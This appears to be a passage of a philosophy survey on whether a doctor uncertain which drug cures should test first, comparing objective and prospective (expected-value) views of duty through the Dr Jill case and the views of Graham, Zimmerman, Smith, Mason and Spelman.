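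In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in an opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects him to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and supposes that the predictor took the agent's response to this offer into account. An agent who looks will do best to take both boxes, whatever he sees. A predictor who foresaw this will probably have left the opaque box empty, so an agent who looks will probably get only $1,000. An agent who refuses to look and takes only the opaque box will probably get $1 million.

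Whether he should refuse is disputed. Evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by how well things are likely to go given that one does it, recommends refusing. Causal decision theory ranks an act only by what it would bring about, and since looking can't change what is in the box, it gives no reason to refuse. But *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also describes predictions that make causal decision theory recommend ignorance.

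A laboratory test is different, because which drug is the cure doesn't depend on anyone's prediction about whether Jill would test. Cases like Jill's usually meet Good's conditions, so the theorem is a reasonable guide to them. It may not hold for agents who are vague about the odds, who misjudge what they have learned, or whose behaviour other people are predicting.

### Whether anyone can do the sum

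All this assumes that Jill has the numbers. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that no real doctor would have them. He is criticizing a common argument for preferring expected value to actual value, that people can't know the actual results of their acts but can at least work out the expected ones.

Feldman agrees that identifying the act with the best actual results is daunting, since the agent would have to know all her alternatives, their consequences until the end of time, and how good those consequences are. But to identify the act with the highest expected value, she would have to know every *possible* outcome of each alternative, its value, and its probability on her evidence, and then do the arithmetic. He calls this second task "double-daunting".

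He illustrates this with Jill. A website lists at least 24,000 drugs that American doctors can prescribe, and with different doses and combinations she has millions of options. Each option has thousands of possible outcomes, if an outcome is a complete way that the world might go. In one outcome he describes, a patient recovers from an upset stomach, feels affectionate towards his wife, and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill can't say what number measures the value of that outcome, or how probable her evidence makes it. John would be dead before she finished evaluating her options. Adding investigations to her list would make the task longer, because each test has its own possible results to consider.

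Some philosophers Feldman criticises accept much of this and say that rough estimates will do. J. J. C. Smart thought that people might sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman replies that an objectivist can say the same, since if guesswork is good enough for finding the act with the highest expected value, it should be good enough for finding the one with the highest actual value.

This reply does not account for the point of the Dr Jill example. A rough attempt to pick the act that will turn out best leads Jill to choose between B and C, and so is likely to kill John. A rough attempt to maximise expected value leads her to test or to prescribe A, which is not likely to kill him.

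Jill also needs far less information than Feldman supposes. Because she is comparing options, she can ignore any outcome that is equally likely whichever she chooses. If she has no reason to think that one drug is more likely than another to lead to the birth of a tyrant, she can ignore that possibility. She doesn't need exact numbers either. If she thinks that a complete cure is only slightly better than a partial one and that death is far worse than either, she can tell that a 90% test isn't good enough. Even a perfect test could gain her no more than the difference in value between the two cures, so she can reject any test whose drawbacks outweigh that difference, without knowing how accurate it is. Real patients will often present harder comparisons, but the example shows that a person can often tell which option has the higher expected value without calculating either value.

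Feldman allows that it can make sense to do the calculation when there are only a few treatments, the doctor can look up their success rates and side effects, and there is no hurry, but he thinks such cases are rare. For people who don't know what they ought to do and want to avoid blame, he suggests other methods, depending on the situation. They might ask an expert, follow conventional morality or, if little is at stake and nobody can advise them, flip a coin. Asking an expert is a way of investigating, so he too thinks that a doctor should sometimes find out more, although he recommends it as a way to avoid blame and not because it is the right act.

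His objection succeeds against the claim that anyone can always apply the prospective view, but it doesn't show that the view is false as a criterion of rightness. Mason defends that criterion without assuming that people can always follow it.

### Harry's colleague

Smith gives a precise version of the same difficulty in the case of Harry, a doctor who can leave his patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. A senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing doesn't have the highest expected value. In Smith's figures, the worst outcome of doing nothing is −30, since the tremor may continue (−10) and the patient may lose the use of a foot (−20). The worst outcomes of the two treatments are −110 and −160. To make the colleague's remark believable, Smith supplies probabilities, which Harry doesn't have, for two of the options. They give doing nothing an expected value of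 −24 and the milder treatment an expected value of 7.

Smith recommends that Harry do nothing, which minimizes his worst possible loss. Zimmerman's general answer is that people in this position ought to do whatever is prospectively best, whether or not they know what it is. Smith thinks this answer undermines Zimmerman's case against the objective view. The prospective view appealed to us because Jill couldn't use the objective one, and if she knew everything she wouldn't need expected value.

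Mason's reply depends on whose beliefs determine what is prospectively best. If the agent's actual beliefs do, the case fails. The colleague has told Harry something about what is best on the colleague's own evidence, but Harry still can't tell which treatment is better. On his own beliefs, doing nothing remains the best choice, so he does no wrong by the prospective standard.

If the standard is instead what a reasonable person would believe in the agent's position, Mason accepts that there is a counterexample. In it, a version of Jill has three options. With the first, her patient will probably lose a foot. The other two are drugs, one of which will cure him and the other kill him. Jill knows that a more reasonable doctor could work out from the same evidence which drug is the cure. She therefore knows that one of the two drugs is prospectively best, but she can't tell which, and she shouldn't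 gamble.

Mason thinks a prospectivist can accept this. In her view the objective and prospective standards both specify a goal, and the fact that some people can't work out how to reach a goal is no objection to it. A separate, subjective sense of "ought" covers what such people should do. This position is consistent, but it means that she can't criticise the objective view on the ground that Jill can't apply it, and she doesn't. She has to rely on her other argument, that risk is part of what makes acts right or wrong.

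The obvious thing for Harry to do is ask his colleague for the probabilities, so Smith has to stipulate that Harry can't get them from the colleague or by his own efforts, just as Jackson had to rule out a test for Jill. If Harry could ask, the answer would move him from an option worth −24 to one worth at least 7, on the colleague's figures. Harry can't calculate this benefit beforehand, because he would need the probabilities to do it.

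But he can see without calculating anything that he ought to ask. Suppose that asking takes a moment and that he trusts the answer. Whatever probabilities he hears, he can still do nothing if that is best, so he will do at least as well as if he had not asked. This is true even if he chooses as cautiously as the agent with the urns. She does badly because she learns which urn the marble comes from but not what is in it, which makes her less certain about her bet. Harry would learn what he was uncertain about. An agent may therefore have a clear duty to investigate on the prospective view even when nobody could put a number on the value of information.

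### Deciding how long to investigate

When investigating does have a downside, Jill has to decide how much of it to do, and that decision also takes time. Before estimating what a test is worth, she might ask whether the estimate is worth making, and before that, whether this question is worth asking. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* describes the general problem. We make every decision by some method, and choosing the method seems to be a further decision, which also needs a method. In daily life people stop at some point, but it is hard to explain why stopping there is rational.

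An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine discusses a related regress about moral guidance. If a moral theory has to include advice for people who are unsure of the facts, it seems that it should also include advice for people who are unsure about that advice, and so on with no obvious limit. Harry's case is a step in this regress, since he needs advice on what to do when he can't apply the advice to maximise expected value. Lin's regress concerns which method to use, so it arises even for someone who knows how to apply every rule.

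As a criterion of rightness, the prospective view doesn't generate either regress. Whether Jill ought to test depends on how the expected value of testing compares with that of her other options, whether or not she has made the comparison. Thinking for another minute is one more option with its own expected value. Certainty is worth only 10 to her, so a plan whose drawbacks were bound to outweigh that benefit wouldn't be worth starting. Trying to settle every question about method before acting would be such a plan, and she would never prescribe a drug. So the prospective view requires her to stop investigating at some point, even if she can't say exactly where.

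The regress is more troublesome for a decision procedure, because Jill has to begin somewhere. But it starts only if she must *decide* on a method before using it. People use many methods out of habit or training, without deciding to, and a rule of thumb used this way can stop the regress. Mason adds that calculating can be the wrong sort of thinking for the occasion, and that relying on settled dispositions or gut feeling may sometimes be best.

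A rule of thumb can also come from calculations done at a better time. A hospital might work out once, with good statistics and no patient waiting, which drugs need a test before anyone prescribes them. The effort would be spread over thousands of patients, and Jill could follow the rule in seconds. "Test if the result could change what you do and the delay is harmless" would be a good rule for most doctors, and it follows closely from the definition of the value of information. It fails when tests are useful only in combination, like Jill's pair of 90% tests, because neither result alone could change what she does.

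When a good rule gives the wrong answer, a prospectivist has to say that a doctor who followed it acted wrongly, though for good reasons. Jill may sensibly apply the hospital's rule, skip both tests and prescribe A, even though another option has a higher expected value.

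## How objectivists account for a duty to investigate

For objectivists, the right drug is the one that would actually cure John, so a doctor who wants to do what is right has good reason to find out which one that is. But testing first has a slightly worse result than guessing correctly, so by the objectivist standard Jill ought not to test. Some objectivists nevertheless derive a duty to test from the standard itself, so that Jill ought to test in the same sense in which she ought to cure John. Others keep the standard unchanged and explain the duty through something else, such as advice about choosing or judgements of blame.

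The objectivist Julia Driver sees an advantage for her side here. As Mason reports her argument, what is prospectively best must somehow depend on what is objectively best, because we need to explain why it would be better if Jill knew more. Mason replies that it would be better simply because the outcome would contain more good, and both standards depend on how much good there is. Both sides can therefore explain why the test is worth having, but they still disagree about whether Jill has to run it.

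### Testing because it leads to the cure

Holly Smith states a principle from which the duty to investigate follows directly. She calls a duty **derivative** if it exists because of the later duties it would lead the agent to fulfil. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, gives the example of someone who must collect a friend from the airport at 9:30 and will manage it only if she leaves home before 8:45. She has a derivative duty to leave before then.

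According to Smith's principle, which Swenson quotes, an agent has an objective derivative duty to acquire information if and only if doing so "would lead the agent subsequently to produce the maximum possible amount of deontic value". Deontic value measures the weight of a duty, so saving a life has more of it than keeping a minor promise. The duty to acquire information is *prima facie*, meaning a weightier duty can override it. Smith wrote the principle for duty-based theories, but a consequentialist can replace deontic value with the value of results.

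One of Smith's own cases shows the appeal of this. Claire, a human resources manager, has to lay off an employee, and justice is best served if she chooses the least productive one. She doesn't know who that is, and if she doesn't find out, the second-best option is to lay off Max, who she believes is the most recent hire. On an objective theory, Claire has a duty to lay off the least productive employee whether or not she investigates, and investigating would lead her to fulfil it. (Smith uses the case to argue that theories which tie duties to beliefs can't explain this so easily.) Similarly, Jill has a duty to cure John, and testing would lead her to do it.

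But a guess might also lead her to do it, so it matters what Jill would do without the test. Philosophers disagree about how an agent's future conduct affects her present duties. According to **actualism**, we should judge an option by what the agent would actually do after taking it. According to **possibilism**, which Zimmerman defends, she ought to take the first step of the best course open to her, even if she would not complete it. Suppose the driver would stop for breakfast if she left home at 8:45, and so miss her friend anyway. A possibilist thinks she still ought to leave at 8:45, because she could then drive straight to the airport. An actualist thinks the driver has no duty to leave early for her friend's sake, because it would achieve nothing.

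Possibilism doesn't help the objectivist explain why Jill should test, since the best course open to her is to prescribe B at once, without testing first. Actualism looks more promising, because Jill might not prescribe B if she didn't test.

| What Jill would do without the test | Value without testing | Value with a perfect test | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 90 | 99 | 9 |
| Give B by luck | 100 | 99 | −1 |
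| Give C | −100 | 99 | 199 |

The objectivist account is strongest in the first row. A sensible doctor who did not test would give A, and she probably knows this about herself. She can therefore work out that testing would have a better actual result than not testing, even though she doesn't know which drug is the cure. Objectivists can thus explain why an ordinary careful doctor ought to test by appealing only to actual results.

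The explanation works less well for careless doctors. Suppose two doctors would both guess if they didn't test, and one would happen to pick B and the other C. They have the same evidence and the same bad habits, but on this account the one who would pick C has a strong duty to test and the other ought not to. Read literally, Smith's principle gives the lucky doctor a *prima facie* duty to test too, because testing would also lead her to the cure. But she would cure John anyway, so the test would bring no benefit to outweigh the extra itching.

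The same problem arises for careful doctors if the test can be wrong. With a 99% accurate test, about one doctor in a hundred would get a misleading result and give C. Her patient's outcome would be worth −101, including the loss of 1 for the delay, whereas giving A without testing would have achieved 90. On this account, she had a duty not to run the test. She couldn't have discovered that duty without knowing that the result would be false, in which case she would also have known which drug was the cure.

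Actualism also has a problem that doesn't depend on luck. On Littlejohn's description of the view, an agent ought to do something if the result would be better than what would happen if she chose to do something else. If Jill would give A if she didn't test, then she ought to test, because 99 is better than 90. But she also ought to prescribe B at once, because 100 is better than the result of anything she would do instead. She can't do both. Jill has a duty to test if we compare testing with not testing, but not if we treat each way of not testing, including prescribing B, as a separate option.

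### Whether Jill can prescribe the cure

The objectivist could exclude B from Jill's options by replying that she can't knowingly prescribe the cure. If someone faces a locked safe and doesn't know the combination, she could physically make every turn needed to open it, yet most people would say that she can't open it. If she had promised to open it, they would tell her to find the combination. If a person ought to do only what she can do, and "can" has this richer sense, then it's false that Jill ought to prescribe the cure by a lucky guess. Her best remaining course is to test and then prescribe whichever drug the test identifies, which is worth 99. Possibilists can now agree that she ought to test, since that is the first step of the best course she can follow.

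This picture is attractive because the test gives Jill an ability she needs to do her duty. But the comparison with the safe is strongest when there are many wrong answers. If only one of a thousand bottles held the cure, it would be natural to say that Jill couldn't cure John without a test. Saying so is much less natural with two bottles, since half the doctors who picked one at random would succeed. Yet her duty to test seems equally clear in both cases.

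The objectivist also has to decide whether handing over B counts as one of Jill's options. She can do it knowingly, as long as we describe it as handing over the bottle marked B. If it counts, its actual result is worth 100 and it beats testing. If it doesn't, then presumably neither does handing over C. But a reckless doctor can hand over either bottle, and we want to be able to call that wrong. We can't do so under a theory that excludes the guess from her options.

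Although the richer sense of "can" excludes lucky guesses from the comparison, it does not help with unreliable tests either. Jill can knowingly test and then prescribe whatever the test points to. If the test would in fact mislead her, this course is worth −101, and on the objective view she ought to give A.

Mason names two papers that rely on a rich reading of "ought implies can", one by Frances Howard-Snyder (1997) and an earlier one of her own (2003). Both use it to defend a subjective account of rightness, which suggests that the argument leads toward subjectivism. *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, by Graham, calls a theory objectivist only if the moral status of an act depends *entirely* on facts other than how things seem from the agent's perspective. A theory is subjectivist if moral status depends entirely on the agent's perspective, and "ecumenical" if it depends partly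 on each. Graham classifies Zimmerman's view as ecumenical because it makes moral status depend mostly on the agent's evidence but treats her options as a matter of objective fact.

The reply from ability is the reverse of Zimmerman's view. It ranks Jill's options by their actual results, but her knowledge determines which options she has. On Graham's classification, an objectivist who adopts this reply has given up objectivism, though she keeps the claim she may care about most, that an option with a better actual result is always better.

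### A sensible method, and who is to blame

Many objectivists rely on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, rather than trying to show that testing is objectively right. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, builds decision procedures into moral theory by arguing that a moral code needs two tiers. The top tier states what is objectively right. The lower tier ranks decision guides for people who don't know enough to apply the top tier directly. Her examples include "Do what will maximize expected value" and "Do what your predecessor in office did in similar circumstances". In simple cases, an act is *subjectively* right for an agent if it follows from the highest-ranked guide that the agent can use and that suits the objective theory.

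Smith includes the second tier because she thinks a moral theory is acceptable only if everyone can use it, at least indirectly, whenever they have to decide. In a separate paper, she says that people often can and should put off a moral decision until they have better information. She compares this to the view that if the United States was going to invade Iraq in 2003, it should have waited until its army was better prepared for the fighting.

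Under the guide about expected value, Jill should test. But Smith's list also includes "Do what is most likely to be objectively right", and under that guide she should guess. The same guide ruled out the safe drug when she had no test. The objectivist therefore needs a reason to rank expected value higher, and it can't be that following expected value leads to right acts more often, because it leads to them less often. Suppose a thousand doctors face Jill's choice. If they all guess, about 500 do what is objectively right, and the total value is about 0. If they all test, none does, and the total is 99,000.

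The objectivist should rank methods by how much good they do, which a consequentialist will gladly accept. This works for a thousand doctors, but for one doctor with one patient, the method that would actually do the most good is whichever one would lead her to choose B. To recommend the test to Jill, the objectivist has to ignore what the method would achieve in her case and use its expected value, which is an average over the cases she might be in. The objective standard supplies the values being averaged, but the reason to test comes from the rule for averaging them.

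Graham doesn't think objectivists should be embarrassed by this. He imagines a purely selfish person who accepts hedonism, the theory that a person's well-being depends only on the pleasures and pains in her life. Hedonism doesn't refer to what anyone believes. Yet when this person is unsure what will happen, she can work out how much pleasure and pain each outcome would involve, apply a reasonable theory of decision-making, and choose accordingly. Graham says she has used hedonism to decide what to do, and that a conscientious person can use an objective moral theory in the same way. Some people would object that she also needs the decision theory, but Graham answers that even a theory based on the agent's beliefs is no use without logical reasoning, and he sees no reason to allow one kind of help and forbid the other.

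This is a good answer to the charge that objectivists have no advice to give. But it doesn't show that Jill has a *duty* to test, since testing is still wrong by the objective standard.

Objectivists can add that whether an act is wrong doesn't settle whether the person is to blame for it. Graham gives the example of taking someone else's jacket from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like his own. He says he has violated the owner's right but isn't to blame if he couldn't have known. In another of his cases, Chen can help Gomez look for her wallet by turning on a light. Chen doesn't know that the switch is connected to a bomb that will kill twenty people. On the objective view, flipping the switch would be wrong, but Graham says Chen would be blameless if she did it and blameworthy if she didn't.

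An objectivist can say the same about Jill. If she guesses and happens to give B, she does the right thing but deserves blame, whereas if she tests, she does something slightly wrong but deserves none. This accounts for much of what people care about when they say that a doctor ought to test, including whether John could fairly resent her. Graham understands blame as a matter of whether guilt, resentment or indignation would be appropriate.

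But Jill knows that testing isn't best, so ignorance can't excuse her as it can Chen and the man in the cloakroom, and her blamelessness needs another explanation. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, proposes that a person is blameworthy for an act only if she believed she had a morally better alternative. If "better" means better in actual results, this condition excuses a doctor who guesses B but not one who tests. The doctor who guesses thinks it as likely as not that B is the best choice, so she doesn't believe she had a better one, whereas the doctor who tests is sure she did. This is no problem for Spelman, who ties obligation to belief, but an objectivist will need another account of blame.

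Spelman also doubts that "wrong but blameless" describes what people think. Jill might say afterward that she should have prescribed B, but Spelman argues that she would not say she had violated a moral obligation by giving A. He concludes that "should" doesn't always express an obligation. His point seems at least as strong for the test. After seeing the result, Jill could regret the time it took and say she should have started with B, but it would be bizarre for her to say she had violated a moral obligation by finding out which drug would kill her patient.

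### Doing and trying

In *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do* (2008), Ingmar Persson suggests as a compromise that we ought to *do* what would actually have the best results, but ought to *try* to do what has the highest expected value. On this view, Jill ought to prescribe B, but she ought to try to test.

One advantage of this is that an objectivist might not need two senses of "ought", because one statement is about doing and the other is about trying. The idea also fits investigation quite well. If Jill sends a sample to the laboratory and the laboratory loses it, she hasn't found out anything, but she has done all that anyone could ask. Ross's later view similarly concerned what a person should "set himself" to do, although Ross thought this depended on what the person believed to be most suitable.

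Trying to test nearly always results in testing, however, so Jill could comply with both halves of Persson's view only by accident, for example if she reached for the test kit and gave John bottle B by mistake. In every normal case, if she succeeds in what she ought to try to do, she does what she ought not to do. Persson accepts something close to this about Jackson's original case. He thinks consequentialists can consistently hold his view even though they are certain that, if they try to maximise expected value, they will most likely fail to maximise actual value. Adding the test doesn't make the view inconsistent, but it means that a successful attempt is now certain not to maximise actual value.

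It is harder to explain why attempts should have a standard of their own. Jill's attempts have actual results too. Trying to test would lead to an outcome worth 99, and trying to hand over B would lead to one worth 100. An objectivist who ranks acts by their results needs a reason not to rank attempts the same way. She could say that an attempt has to start from what the agent knows. Jackson would agree, and would ask why the same isn't true of the act being attempted. Persson's distinction implies, sensibly, that Jill should try to test, but that duty comes from expected value and not from the objective standard.

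### Graver and lesser wrongs

Like Zimmerman, Graham thinks that the moral "ought" has a single sense. He gives the objectivist's account of it, so he has to explain why a conscientious Jill would choose something that she believes to be wrong. He argues that a conscientious person cares about how serious a wrong is as well as whether she commits one, and killing John would be a far more serious wrong than failing to cure him completely. Graham makes this the centre of his defence in a later chapter, *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, where he argues that the more wrong an option is, the more a conscientious person is concerned to avoid it.

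Graham's account extends easily to the test. A simple measure of a wrong's seriousness is how far its result falls short of the best result Jill could have achieved.

| Option | Shortfall if B is the cure | Shortfall if C is the cure | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then prescribe the cure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B now | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| C now | 200 | 0 | 100 |

If Jill tests, she will certainly commit a trivial wrong. If she guesses, she has a 50% chance of killing somebody and otherwise does nothing wrong. It is easy to see why a conscientious person would test. This comparison also supplies the explanation missing from the appeal to blame, since nobody would resent a doctor for knowingly committing a wrong of 1 to avoid risking a wrong of 200.

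Zimmerman replied that the difference between Graham's objectivism and his own prospectivism is only verbal. The table suggests why. Ranking the options from smallest to largest average shortfall gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected value. The two orders always match, because an act's average shortfall is the average value of the best available result minus the act's expected value, and the average value of the best result is the same for every act.

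In 2018, Smith reviewed the exchange between Graham and Zimmerman and argued that Graham's theory faces a dilemma. If it leads to different choices from Zimmerman's, those choices are implausible. If it leads to the same choices, it does not seriously challenge Zimmerman's theory.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. Graham could say that wrongs become graver faster than losses grow, so that gravity is, for instance, the square of the shortfall. Expected value favours using the 99% accurate test, which has a downside of 1, over giving A. But if the test misleads Jill, she falls short by 201, and the square of that is 40,401. The average gravity of testing is then about 405, while giving A has a gravity of 100. On this weighting, Jill would skip the test and give A. This doesn't seem implausible, since testing brings a 1 in 100 chance of killing John to improve his skin.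 But a prospectivist can adopt the same weighting, because the prospective view doesn't commit her to simple expected value, and the two views would then agree again.

Mason reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Suppose a deity gives us a ranking of wrong acts. If the deity also says how much worse each act is than the next, the numbers work just like amounts of badness, and people can weigh them against risks as a prospectivist would. If the deity gives only the order, nobody can tell whether a small chance of a grave wrong is worse than the certainty of a minor one, so the ranking doesn't help Jill. Mason therefore thinks that Graham's proposal is either unworkable or the same as hers in clumsier words. She would call B the best drug and stop saying that it was wrong to prescribe anything else.

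If testing is morally wrong, Graham still has to explain what "ought" means in "Jill ought to test". In his original defence of objectivism (2010), he called it a pragmatic "ought", which here means that testing is the best way for Jill to pursue her goals, given what she believes. Graham says the devil could use the same "ought" if he told himself that he ought to cause a plague instead of an earthquake because a plague would cause more suffering.

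Smith objects that people can see what Jill morally ought to do even if Jill doesn't care about morality. A doctor whose only goal was to get home early still ought to test, but a pragmatic "ought" that depended on her goals would imply that she should skip the test. Graham later revised his account so that the relevant "ought" is a rational one, concerning what Jill should do if she had the goals of a morally conscientious person. Smith replies that this brings morality back in, because Jill might live up to many ideals, including financial and athletic ones, and "Jill ought to test" invokes the moral one. She gives the example of an artist who wants to know whether orange or blue would look better in his painting. Telling him which color he *financially* ought to choose would be no use, even if the advice named the more beautiful one.

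Smith also points out that Graham distinguishes an objective pragmatic "ought" from a subjective one. Graham rejected two moral senses of "ought" because they would give Jill conflicting answers, but two pragmatic senses would do the same. This seems the weakest part of his position. His account of graver and lesser wrongs explains very well why a good doctor would test, but for Graham the sentence "Jill ought to test" doesn't express a moral obligation.

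Even so, the disagreement with Zimmerman is substantive. Suppose Jill runs a test that is almost always right, but it wrongly recommends the poison, and John dies. On the objective view, she has done him a grave though innocent wrong, just as Graham says he violates the owner's right when he takes the wrong jacket by mistake. According to Littlejohn, Zimmerman thinks people have rights against others' imposing risks on them, but not against harm as such. This seems to imply that someone who causes harm owes no compensation unless her act was risky from her own point of view. So Graham and Zimmerman would both have Jill run the test, but they may disagree about what she owes John's family afterwards. Graham also thinks that when people learn more about a choice, they take themselves to be learning what their obligations were all along. On that view, the test would be a way for Jill to discover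 a duty she already has.

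## Whether investigating reveals a duty or creates one

Graham thinks the test would show Jill a duty she already has, and this leads to an argument for the objective view. Like the argument against that view, it starts from the fact that people investigate. Jill goes to the laboratory because she doesn't know which drug she ought to give John. When the result points to B, she says, "So I ought to give him B." She sounds as if she has discovered her duty rather than just acquired it.

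On the prospective view, she does seem to have acquired a new duty. Before the test, her evidence gave drug B an even chance of killing John, so she had no duty to give it to him. The result changed her evidence and so changed her duty. If the laboratory had been closed, her duty would have been to give drug A, and she could have known that without any test. So it's hard to see what question the test helped her answer.

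### The argument from new information

Ross raised the point in *The Right and the Good*, when he still held the objective view. He imagined moving from partial knowledge, which made one act seem to be his duty, to perfect knowledge, which made a different act seem so. He thought he would then say that the different act had been the right one for him to do. Graham revived the argument in 2010, as Spelman reports. Applied to Jill, it has six steps:

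1. Before the test, Jill's beliefs and evidence did not favour B over C.
2. After the test, she judges that she ought to give John B.
3. It seems to her that B was the drug she ought to give him all along, and that only her knowledge has changed.
4. Things are as they seem to her.
5. So, before the test, B was already the drug she ought to give (from 3 and 4).
6. So what she ought to do did not depend on her beliefs or her evidence (from 1 and 5).

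An opponent can deny that it seems this way to Jill, say that it seems so but isn't, or accept everything through line 5 and deny that line 6 follows. Each reply has a defender.

Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, puts the difficulty more sharply, although he thinks that what a person ought to do depends on her evidence. He grants that such a view can explain why Jill ought to test, since her present evidence indicates that John will do better if she does. But it has more trouble explaining how testing helps her work out which drug she ought to give. If that depends on the evidence she has when she prescribes, she could get an equally correct answer without testing, or even by destroying some of her evidence if that would make the answer clearer.

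### A colleague who knows the cure

The same difficulty arises when Jill learns from another person. Suppose there is no test, and Jill concludes, "I ought to give him A." A colleague who knows which drug cures says, "No, you ought to give him B," and tells her how he knows. Jill says, "You're right, I was wrong."

The colleague seems to say something true that contradicts what Jill said and answers the question she was asking herself, and it seems sensible for her to take back her conclusion. The objective view explains all of this, because on that view both doctors are talking about what would in fact be best for John. On the prospective view, the colleague's remark looks false, since Jill's evidence still supports A when he makes it.

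Graham's other argument from 2010 has the same structure. Phoebe has promised Kenneth that she will turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is now 6, but all her evidence indicates that it isn't. She asks you what she is obliged to do. You know the time, so you tell her that she is obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks your answer is true, and that no plausible theory which ties duties to beliefs or evidence can explain why. Spelman points out that such a theory can explain it once you have spoken, because your answer gives Phoebe evidence about the time. He therefore changes the story so that you only think Phoebe is obliged to turn on the light and never tell her. Your unspoken judgement can't affect her evidence, so if it is true, the objectivist is right.

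### Whether Jill would call it a discovery

Spelman thinks the subjective and prospective views can explain why people talk of discovering their duties as well as the objective view can. He follows Mason, who replied to Graham that ordinary speech sometimes favours one view and sometimes another. People who give up racist beliefs often say they have found out what they owed others all along. Spelman thinks people usually say this when they believe they should have known better from the start.

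He contrasts this with a case of Graham's. Luke has two syringes, one holding a cure for his patient Nathan and the other a lethal poison. Somebody has switched the labels, so the syringe Luke plans to use holds the poison. If someone tells him about the labels, he will change his mind about which syringe he ought to use. But Spelman thinks Luke is at least as likely to say that his obligation has changed as that he has discovered one he already had.

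The prospective view explains the racist's remark if the evidence against his beliefs was available to him all along. Similarly, if the laboratory's report had been unread on Jill's desk, she might well say that she should have been giving John B since Monday. On the subjective view, it is less clear how she could have had that duty before she read the report.

Jill's actual case falls between these two. Nobody thinks she should have known that B was the cure, yet "So I ought to give him B" still sounds like a discovery. But if someone asked her whether she was obligated, the night before the test, to give John an unidentified drug from the bottle marked B, she would surely say no. She has found out which drug is the cure, and she now knows what to do. Line 3 attributes a stronger opinion to her, and it isn't obvious that she holds it.

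Spelman answers the problem of advice by distinguishing "ought" from moral obligation. He is willing to grant that Jill ought to give B, as her colleague says, but he denies that she is morally obliged to. Doctors ask better-informed doctors what they should do about a rash, not what they are morally obliged to do. People who want moral advice go to an impartial friend, a priest or an ethicist. They usually describe the situation as they see it and ask what they owe in it, so they don't seem to assume that their obligations are independent of what they know.

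Spelman thinks that neither Jill nor the colleague could truly say afterwards that Jill had violated an obligation by giving A. If she was never obligated to give B, then a colleague who tells her beforehand that she is "morally obligated" to give it says something false. Spelman thinks the colleague's statement sounds true because it succeeds as a recommendation, which is mainly what Jill wants from him.

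Separating "ought" from obligation in this way is risky for Spelman's side, because an objectivist can treat the duty to investigate the same way, as Graham does with his rational "ought". Spelman could answer that a doctor who guessed when she could have tested would have to admit that she violated an obligation, even if she guessed correctly.

Spelman looks for a general principle that would make your silent judgement about Phoebe true. In one of his cases, which bears directly on investigating, Phoebe could use a watch but prefers to judge the time by the sun, and she thinks it is 5 o'clock when it is 6. An objectivist will say that she did wrong by failing to turn on the light. Spelman thinks it is at least as plausible that she did wrong by failing to use a watch, and both rival views can say this, because she knew she should use one. He thinks that saying she violated both duties would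 penalise her twice for one fault. An objectivist may not mind this, because Kenneth could reasonably complain about the light even if Phoebe had used a watch and it had stopped.

### A false answer that Jill needs to hear

According to Spelman, Zimmerman replies that the colleague may be obliged to tell Jill that she ought to give B, because saying so is best on the colleague's own evidence, but that what he tells her is false. Mason suggests instead that the colleague's remark is short for something like "the evidence from my point of view favours B".

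Prichard and Ross gave a related answer, that the colleague anticipates a truth his own remark will bring about. Once Jill has heard him, her evidence will support B. Using John Gibbons's example, Kiesewetter compares this to telling a driver "You want to go left at the light", when the driver has no such wish until he hears it. Kiesewetter thinks the comparison shows what is wrong with the answer, because someone giving directions is not trying to report what the driver already wants, whereas an adviser does seem to be trying to tell Jill what she ought to do.

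Zimmerman's reply also fits poorly with his own argument that "ought" has a single moral sense. In that argument, Jill insists that her well-informed friend name one drug. On the prospective view, the correct answer is the drug that her evidence supports, but any decent friend would name the one he knows to be best for John. Zimmerman can explain why the friend ought to do that, but he must also say that Jill is better off with a false answer to her sincere question about her duty. This is a real problem for his view, though perhaps a smaller one than having to say that she ought to guess.

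### One "ought" for the doctor and another for her adviser

Someone who thinks that "ought" has several senses can say that both doctors' claims are true. Jill means that A is best on her evidence, and the colleague means that B is best on his. But if they mean different things, it is hard to explain why he says "No" and why she would take back her claim.

Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, try to keep the different senses and explain the "No". They think a sentence about what someone ought to do is incomplete until the context supplies a body of information, which need not be the speaker's own. Their example comes from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, who adapted it from Regan and Derek Parfit. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, A or B, and a flood is coming. An agent who doesn't know which shaft they are in can block one shaft but not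 both. As far as he knows, blocking the right shaft will save all ten, blocking the wrong one will save none, and blocking neither will save nine. An adviser knows that an attempt to block A will fail, and that the water will then kill one miner whichever shaft they are in. He also knows that with neither shaft blocked, all ten will live if they are in A and die if they are in B.

| Option | Expected survivors on the agent's information | Expected survivors on the adviser's information |
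|---|---|---|
| Block A | 5 | 9 |
| Block B | 5 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 5 |

The agent concludes that he ought to block neither shaft, and the adviser tells him that he ought to block A. This sounds as much like a correction as the colleague's remark to Jill. But the adviser knows that blocking A is not the best act, because one of the other two would save all ten miners, although the adviser can't tell which. On the objective view, then, he knows that his advice is false.

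The same point applies to Jill's test. Suppose she concludes that she ought to give A, and a colleague who doesn't know which drug cures says, "No, you ought to run the test. The laboratory can do it in an hour." What he says seems true, and it seems to contradict her and answer her question. It would be sensible for her to change her mind. Yet the objective view implies that she ought not to test, since giving B at once would be better. So if the exchange about drug B supports the objective view, this one counts against it. Graham can say that this colleague is using the rational "ought", but then Graham too has two senses of "ought" in what sounds like a single kind of conversation.

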